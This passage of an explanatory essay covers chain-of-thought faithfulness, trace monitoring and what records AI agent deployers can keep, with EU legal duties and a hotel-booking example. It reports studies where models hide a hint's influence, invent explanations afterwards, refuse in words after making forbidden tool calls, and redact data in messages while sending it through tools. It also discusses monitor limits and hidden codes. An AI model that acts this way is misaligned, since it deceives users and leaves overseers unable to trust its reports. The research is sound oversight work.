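2. The model answers the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
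3. The tester keeps only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. The tester counts how many traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They showed that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the position of the correct answers, could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model that had learned to exploit the hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

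Later results vary widely. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, and hints in the text changed 10,276 answers. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The type of hint also mattered:

| Reason the hint gives for the answer | Changed answers | Traces that acknowledged it |
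|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain it | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, a company's routine instructions may be among the influences least likely to appear in a trace.

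These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. The table uses Claude Sonnet 4's classification of whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A more lenient procedure accepted any trace with a telltale phrase and sent the rest to three other models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Nearly all of the professor-hint traces apparently mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as relying on his opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition and possible updates to the model. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed by chance.

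The message that follows the trace mentions these influences much less often. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer. The hint appeared only in the thought block in 55.4% of them, in both the thought block and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young interprets a similar gap as suppression, but there is little reason to discuss the hint in a short answer to a multiple-choice question. Whatever the cause, a company that keeps its agent's messages and discards the thought blocks will lose many of these mentions.

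The travel company could apply the method to its own agent by rerunning saved conversations without the line about Friday rooms. If some bookings change, it can check whether the original traces mentioned the line. This only works for influences that someone at the company thinks to test.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

A trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but the reasons it does state may still have produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accuse the hint method of confusing these two failings. They measured how much of a hint's effect passed through traces that never mentioned it:

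```
direct effect   = P(hinted answer | question with hint, trace written without it)
                - P(hinted answer | question alone, trace written without it)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question alone, trace written with the hint)
                - P(hinted answer | question alone, trace written without it)
```

With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint led the models to write a different argument, and that argument still shifted their answers after the researchers removed the hint from the question. When tags in the question revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, so the reasoning traces had less influence on what the models answered.

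The Friday booking could work the same way as the professor hint. The company could test this by putting the trace about availability into a copy of the conversation with the standing instruction removed. If the agent still booked Friday, the trace would be passing on the instruction's influence even though the instruction doesn't appear in it.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the models would mention the hint if they wrote more traces. With 16 attempts, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, produced at least one trace that mentioned the professor in close to 90% of cases. More attempts had little effect for the other types of hint. Even a low rate of mentions per trace could produce the 90% figure. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. A company investigating one booking could still rerun it and read the new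 traces for influences that the original trace left out. It would then have to test whether those influences affected the original booking.

Most of the models in these experiments had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint performed poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of the tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings didn't change.

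### Asking the agent afterwards

A customer or an auditor might try to fill a gap in the trace by asking the agent why it acted. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such answers by planting a reason in the trace, so they knew what the model should disclose.

The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The researchers then began the model's thought block with a first-person sentence giving a reason to leave Einstein out. One version gave an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the speaker hated humans. The other gave a plausible one, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The model continued the thought and wrote its list, and the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned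 Einstein.

They ran each request 100 times per condition on three open models:

| Result | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, no planted thought | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, extreme reason planted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item listed, plausible reason planted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Model disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Model disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

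The planted thought usually changed the list, but on average only 8% of the models' replies disclosed the extreme reason. Many of the others gave invented explanations, such as a preference for scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century or for a range of fields. Some were vague and gave no invented reason.

These disclosure rates may be too low. A reply counted as disclosure only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. Hao and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether they asked the question after all 30,000 runs with a planted thought or only after those in which the model had omitted the item. If they asked after every run, some replies explained an omission that hadn't happened, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

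In another example, the extreme reason was moved to different places and DeepSeek-R1 was asked for a list of important American presidents. When the reason was in the user's message, the model later explained that the user had told it to leave out Lincoln. When the reason was in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions, the model cited historical criteria instead. That prompt also described the thought block as private, which could have encouraged the model to withhold the reason. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it resembles the case of the Friday rooms.

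If the hotel customer asks why the agent booked Friday, the agent might reply, "Friday was the date in your original request." This may well be true, but the model wrote the explanation only after the customer asked. If the chat template has removed the model's earlier reasoning, the model has to explain the booking from the remaining messages and tool results, much as an outsider would.

An auditor should therefore note when the agent gave such an answer and check it against the records from the time of the booking. The answer may suggest something to test, such as whether the agent reused its first search. But it doesn't independently confirm the trace, even if the two agree, because the model may have read the trace before answering.

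### Preferences that arrive through tools

Some influences reach the agent through its tools. An AI travel agent might look up a customer's loyalty profile, infer from old emails that she prefers expensive hotels, and offer her only those. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models record such decisions in their traces.

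The test used questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's outlook. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers looked for a statement in the trace that the model would adapt its answer, since a trace can mention a preference without recording a decision to follow it. They then calculated:

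```
unrecorded adoption = F x (1 - R)

F = share of answers that follow the preference
R = share of those answers whose trace records the decision
```

In all 15 open models, traces recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer it. Models adopted the preference without recording that decision 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool result than from a user message, although the text about the preference was identical. Traces are therefore more likely to leave out influences such as the loyalty profile and the old emails.

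The study measured what the traces reported but did not measure what caused the answers. With only two sides, an answer could match the preferred one by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. The rates depended on which model judged the traces, though the main findings held with a second judge.

The researchers told the models to attribute relevant information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. This instruction narrowed the gap in openness between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In some cases the gap narrowed only because the models had become less open about preferences in user messages. A deployer who adds such an instruction should measure the disclosure rate for each source instead of assuming that the traces have improved.

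As with the line about Friday rooms, the company can rerun the conversation without the loyalty profile and see whether the agent offers cheaper hotels.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

An agent's written refusal may also leave out a forbidden tool call it has already made. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools with access to sensitive records and asked the models to misuse the tools. Even when the instructions told the models to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool, 219 of about 4,500 runs ended with a refusal after the model had already made a forbidden call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused. Newer versions of several of these models have since appeared.

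Some of these cases are less contradictory than they seem, because the agent calls its tools before it writes its final message. It may have looked up a record and then declined to reveal it. But an auditor can't tell from "I can't share that information" whether the agent accessed the record. In other runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its message while sending the real values in a tool call. An auditor could see this only in a log that includes the arguments of each call.

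Some reasoning traces mentioned the danger before the call. A keyword search classified 222 of 254 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as acknowledging a risk and then acting anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira treat these counts as approximate because they don't know the search's error rate. In one trace, the model identified an attempt to get around its security rules and resolved to follow proper practice. It then reasoned that the access controls would limit what the user could see, and requested four production credentials. In that run, the enforcement software blocked the requests.

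That trace is more useful than the refusals because it contains the assumption that made the call seem acceptable, and the company could correct that assumption in its instructions. A reviewer who stopped reading where the agent resolved to follow proper practice would have expected the opposite of what it did. Software that searched traces for signs of risk could have flagged the run before the call, even if the trace left out other influences.

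### An explanation or a warning sign

Researchers disagree about how much the usefulness of a reasoning trace proves. Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a trace can be coherent without reflecting how the model reached its answer. About a quarter of the recent papers they surveyed that centred on chain of thought treated it as making a model interpretable. Emmons and colleagues replied in the same year that, for monitoring an agent as it runs, the important question is whether a monitor can detect the behaviour of interest. Li, Ma and colleagues cover both positions in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). They ask researchers to support the claim that a trace reflects how the model reached its answer separately from the claim that it helps a monitor detect behaviour.

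In two experiments, evidence for one claim didn't establish the other. In one of them, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. Changing the activations associated with identifying a flaw altered its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random changes. This is some evidence that the step described in the trace mattered to the answer. But when a panel of three models graded the analyses, it matched the human grades only 42% of the time, even though it had the code, the trace and the reference answer. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

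The other experiment used an authority hint. A monitor distinguished changed from unchanged answers in all 22 test cases, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show whether the trace was faithful or even useful. The hint was mentioned in 73% of the traces, but seven attempts to locate where it acted inside the model failed.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a trace should list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. An invented assessment for the travel company might look like this:

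| Link | What the company found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the trace | Removing the line about Friday rooms changed 12 of 100 bookings, and none of the 12 original traces mentioned it | Unsupported |
| From the trace to the booking | Swapping traces changed the night in 90 of 100 conversations | Supported |
| From the trace and booking to the monitor's verdict | On new conversations, software caught 45 of 50 wrong dates with the trace and 20 without it, with equally few false alarms | Supported |

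Under this scheme, the company could use the software to flag suspicious bookings but couldn't present a trace to a customer as the full reason for a booking. The labels are rather coarse, since evidence usually comes in degrees. A deployer that rents its model can test the top link only by changing the model's input.

Barez and colleagues' warning seems right for a disputed booking, where a single omitted influence can make the explanation wrong. The reply is right about screening thousands of conversations, as long as the trace improves detection, but sometimes it barely does. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers adapted to a preference and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the trace to the conversation and final answer raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 for preferences in user messages, with no clear gain for preferences from tools. A company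 should test its monitor with and without the traces before relying on them.

### What has no slot

A dialogue state also leaves things out, but the company can predict most of the omissions from the list of slots. If the list has no slot for unsold rooms, no saved state will include them. A reasoning trace could include them in one conversation and omit them in the next, so an omission from a trace is harder to interpret.

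A missing slot does less harm when code chooses the action from the state alone, because the instruction about Friday rooms can then affect the booking only by changing a value that the code reads.

If a language model fills the slots, an instruction in its prompt could still lead it to record Friday. The company can check for this with the hint method, by running the tracker on the same messages with and without the instruction and comparing the check-in dates.

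## What deployers can obtain, keep and disclose

The travel company writes all the records it needs to run its state tracker with and without an instruction. But the supplier decides whether to return the model's reasoning, and the three best-known suppliers return at most a summary.

### What the suppliers return

As of November 2026, OpenAI does not return raw reasoning from the models it hosts. A deployer can request a summary, though for the latest models OpenAI may first want to verify the organisation. If the deployer chooses not to have its responses stored, OpenAI returns the reasoning as an encrypted block. The deployer cannot read this block but can send it with its next request so that the model can continue from it.

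Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, describes a similar arrangement. No setting returns the raw reasoning text, and newer models also leave out the summary by default. A company using these models that has never changed the default is logging empty thought blocks. Asking for the reasoning in the reply isn't a reliable alternative, because several Claude models may refuse.

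The June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini thinking*, which predates Gemini 4, also offers an encrypted block and an optional summary. The summary can be empty if the request needed little reasoning.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the deployer access to more of the reasoning. DeepSeek returns the reasoning as ordinary text even when it hosts the model itself. In an example from DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes that it first needs tomorrow's date, looks up the current date, works out that tomorrow is 20 April and requests the forecast for that day. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model writes out the same date and reuses it without another lookup. A trace like this from the Mill Hotel booking might have shown where the Friday date came from.

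| Model | What the deployer can read | What it can keep but not read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Summary, on request | Encrypted reasoning, if OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Claude | Summary, on request for newer models | Encrypted reasoning |
| Gemini (June 2026) | Summary, on request and sometimes empty | Encrypted reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Raw reasoning | Nothing |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | Raw reasoning | Nothing |

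Deployers' access to a model's reasoning can change when they upgrade to a newer version. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. One reason providers withhold the full text is that competitors could use it to train their own models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions as safeguards against this.

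### Tests that an encrypted block rules out

An encrypted block is still useful for replay. The company can resend the conversation up to the point just before the booking, with the block unchanged, and see how often the agent books Friday again. This works only while the supplier offers that model.

Deployers can no longer run the swap test with these blocks. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes a piece of reasoning if the deployer has edited anything before it. Recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, make a similar check and may reject the whole request. The deployer therefore can't change "Saturday" to "Sunday" in the conversation while keeping the original reasoning, and it can't edit the reasoning because it can't read it. It can still change the conversation and let the model reason again, which shows whether the customer's words affected the booking, but not whether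 the original reasoning did.

An outside auditor may also have to use the deployer's account. OpenAI discards reasoning that one organisation generated and another submits, and Anthropic ties the reasoning blocks from several of its models to the account that produced them or to a linked one.

Even if it runs no tests, the company needs to know which earlier reasoning the model could still use. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 drop reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 keeps it. OpenAI's responses show which rule applied, and the company can also look up why OpenAI removed a reasoning block. Both facts belong in the log because they are the closest substitute for the exact input text, which the deployer of an open model can save.

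### What a summary loses

Suppose this was the agent's raw reasoning when it booked the Mill Hotel:

```
She accepts the Mill Hotel. I searched for 20 March and the room was
95. She also mentions Saturday. She probably means that she checks
out on Saturday. Book 20 March, one night.
```

The company might receive this summary:

```
The customer has accepted the Mill Hotel, so I'm completing the
booking for one night.
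```

The summary is true, but it leaves out the misreading that caused the error. With the raw text, the company could have seen that the agent noticed "Saturday" but took it for the day of departure, and could have changed the agent's instructions.

Anthropic has a different model write the reasoning summary, and the model that acts never receives it. The summary's wording can't have influenced the booking, so editing it wouldn't test what caused the booking. An investigator who relies on the summary has to assume that the hidden reasoning produced the action and that the summary reports this reasoning correctly. The deployer can't check the second assumption because it doesn't have the original reasoning.

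Summaries can also leave things out deliberately. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that deployers of the company's open models show users a summary instead of the raw text. According to the document, OpenAI's own products use a summarising model that reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. This protects users, but the blocked content could include what an investigator needs.

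Some actions may have no summary. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who seems to be on OpenAI's staff replied that missing summaries are expected for the older o3 model under some conditions, particularly when a request includes tools, and mentioned an improved process for GPT-5. A deployer can easily count how many of its agent's tool calls arrive without a summary, and should do so before promising anyone an explanation.

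OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, which gives a rough idea of how much the summary leaves out. If the agent used 1,800 reasoning tokens and the summary has 30 words, most of the text is missing, and the deployer can't tell whether any of it mattered. A summary is most useful as a source of leads. If it mentions the earlier search for Friday, the deployer can remove that search from a copy of the conversation and run the agent again to see whether it acts differently.

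Research on omissions from reasoning traces has mostly used raw traces from open models, so the published omission rates don't apply directly to summaries. A summary can also omit things that the original trace mentioned.

### One platform's trace

Many companies run their agents on a platform that records each step for them. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models and agents, is one example. Its trace is optional, and the service sends it alongside the agent's response. Using fields from AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace*, an abridged and invented entry for the hotel booking might contain:

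```
agent version   7
prompt          [the text sent to the model at this step]
settings        temperature 0
raw response    [the text the model returned]
rationale       The customer accepts the Mill Hotel. I will book now.
function        book_room
parameters      hotel = Mill Hotel, check_in = 2026-03-20, nights = 1
observation     confirmed, reference H-4471
```

Other entries record how the platform classified the customer's message, whether a content filter intervened, and why a step failed. If several agents work together, the trace also lists the chain of agents that passed the request along.

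This is a good event log, mainly because it includes the prompt for each step and the exact parameters of the call, so the company can see whether the prompt contained "Saturday" when the model requested Friday. The listed fields don't include a dialogue state, the source of each parameter or the values the customer confirmed, so the company would have to add these itself.

AWS describes the rationale as the agent's reasoning process, but the call may not have depended on it. The platform can record only the reasoning that the model's supplier returns. With a recent Claude model, even the "raw response" presumably contains no raw reasoning.

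### Proposals that leave out the deployer

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish more about their models' reasoning. Working from a list of 21 candidates, they recommend five kinds of disclosure:

- access to raw reasoning, and relevant details of the model's architecture, for qualified third parties
- a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning
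- results from several tests of faithfulness, before and after training
- the share of harmful actions that a monitor misses
- how much a monitor improves when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions

The faithfulness tests would include planting hints and altering the reasoning. Another test would reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. This can reveal a hidden code, because a model that relies on the exact words should do worse when they change.

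Davies and Bearman also compared the public disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with this list. They rated all three complete on the last item and partial on the other four. A partial rating typically meant a developer had covered only one domain or method, published the result outside its standard report on the model, or given summaries instead of raw data. The developers measure these items differently, so a deployer can't use the results to rank their models.

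The faithfulness results would be the most useful to the travel company. If a supplier's new model scored much worse than its predecessor, the company would know to repeat its own tests before upgrading. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. But the scores would describe a model's behaviour across the developer's tests, and couldn't explain any individual booking.

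Davies and Bearman would give the raw reasoning to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the developers, but their examples don't include deployers. Their caution is understandable, because almost any business can become a deployer, including a competitor that wants training data. As a possible compromise, an independent body could read the reasoning behind a disputed action and report what it found. There is some precedent for confidential access, since developers shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment in 2026. That assessment was about the models in general, however, and a service for individual disputes would need a way to locate the reasoning behind one customer's booking.

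### Which records European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A bank's agent that decides who gets a loan would probably be high-risk. Most customer-service agents are in neither group, nor is an agent that books hotels, handles ordinary refunds or only answers questions about opening hours.

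The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires systems that qualify to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, calls for events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, to monitor it once it is on the market, and to monitor its operation by deployers, but it doesn't mention a model's reasoning.

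Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the system, to keep these logs for at least six months if they control them. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer doesn't control reasoning that its supplier never returns, so Article 26 doesn't require it to keep that text. These duties were to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU's Omnibus law of 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For the products in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028.

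Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses an AI system's output to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that the deployer must give the explanation, not the company that built the model. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A deployer could meet this requirement by clearly stating the criteria and facts, if these actually determined the result.

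The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system falls into the high-risk categories. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. A wrong hotel date may not be significant enough, but an agent's decision to cancel a contract or refuse credit could easily be.

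In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU considered what this information has to include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

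This is very close to replay with an edited dialogue state. If code decides refunds from the state, the company can change one value, run the rule again and tell the customer, "You would have received a refund if you had cancelled a day earlier." If a model decides, the company can change the same fact in the conversation and compare repeated runs, but it can only estimate how likely a refund would have been.

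Because of the word "actually", the ruling also requires the explanation to be faithful. A fluent reasoning trace that had no effect on the decision wouldn't describe the principles the company applied. The ruling doesn't require the company to hand over a chain of thought.

If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling didn't concern a language model with hidden reasoning, so it is unclear what an authority would do if the deployer had never received the reasoning.

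| Provision | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keeping those logs for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15, with C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |

### A case decided on the chatbot's words

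*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a customer may need few of these records. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

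The evidence included a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal noted that the airline had given it no information about the nature of the chatbot, and it decided the case without investigating why the chatbot's answer was wrong.

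The Mill Hotel customer could argue her case in much the same way, using her messages and the booking confirmation. The company couldn't defend itself by producing a trace in which the agent mistakes Saturday for the day of departure. Records of how the company tested the agent might help more, since the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

One small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information. An agent's reasons matter more in some other disputes. If customers claim that an agent refuses refunds to people with foreign names, the company has to find out whether the name made a difference. It could rerun the same conversations with only the names changed, which would be better evidence than reasoning traces that never mention names.

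### Whether to keep the reasoning

A company that does receive raw reasoning has to decide how long to store it. The best argument for keeping it is that nobody can recreate it later, since a replay produces new text, perhaps from an updated model. The original trace can contain a mistaken assumption, like the one about Saturday, that no other record would show. With stored traces, the company can also check whether its agent's written reasons predict its actions before relying on those reasons.

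One argument against keeping or disclosing reasoning traces is that they may contain sensitive information. An agent's reasoning may repeat a customer's address or card details, or include a guess that she is ill because she asked for an accessible room. Under the GDPR, the company may keep personal data only for as long as it needs it, and the customer can ask for a copy. OpenAI warns that raw reasoning from gpt-oss may also reveal the deployer's instructions, and advises against showing it to users. The travel company would probably not want customers to read its rule about unsold Friday rooms.

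Traces also carry a legal risk, which gives a company a reason not to collect text it never intends to examine. A trace containing "the customer clearly wants Saturday, but I will book Friday" would look like an admission in court, even if tests showed that the sentence had no effect on the booking. A company shouldn't delete traces to hide such sentences, and it may have a duty to preserve them once a dispute begins.

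The company can't search encrypted reasoning for personal data, remove a card number from it or explain its contents to the customer. Unless the company plans to replay conversations, it has little reason to keep the encrypted blocks after the conversation ends.

It seems sensible to keep the event log for as long as customers can bring claims, and raw reasoning traces for a much shorter time. The company can store the traces separately, restrict who may read them, and keep those from disputed or flagged conversations for longer. If the main log contains only a fingerprint of each trace, as it can for customers' messages, the company can delete the text later.

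How long a company keeps traces should depend on when customers discover mistakes. Someone who books in March for a stay in August may not notice a wrong date until she arrives. If the company deletes traces 30 days after the booking, the trace of her booking will be gone by the time she complains, so the company should count the 30 days from the end of the stay.
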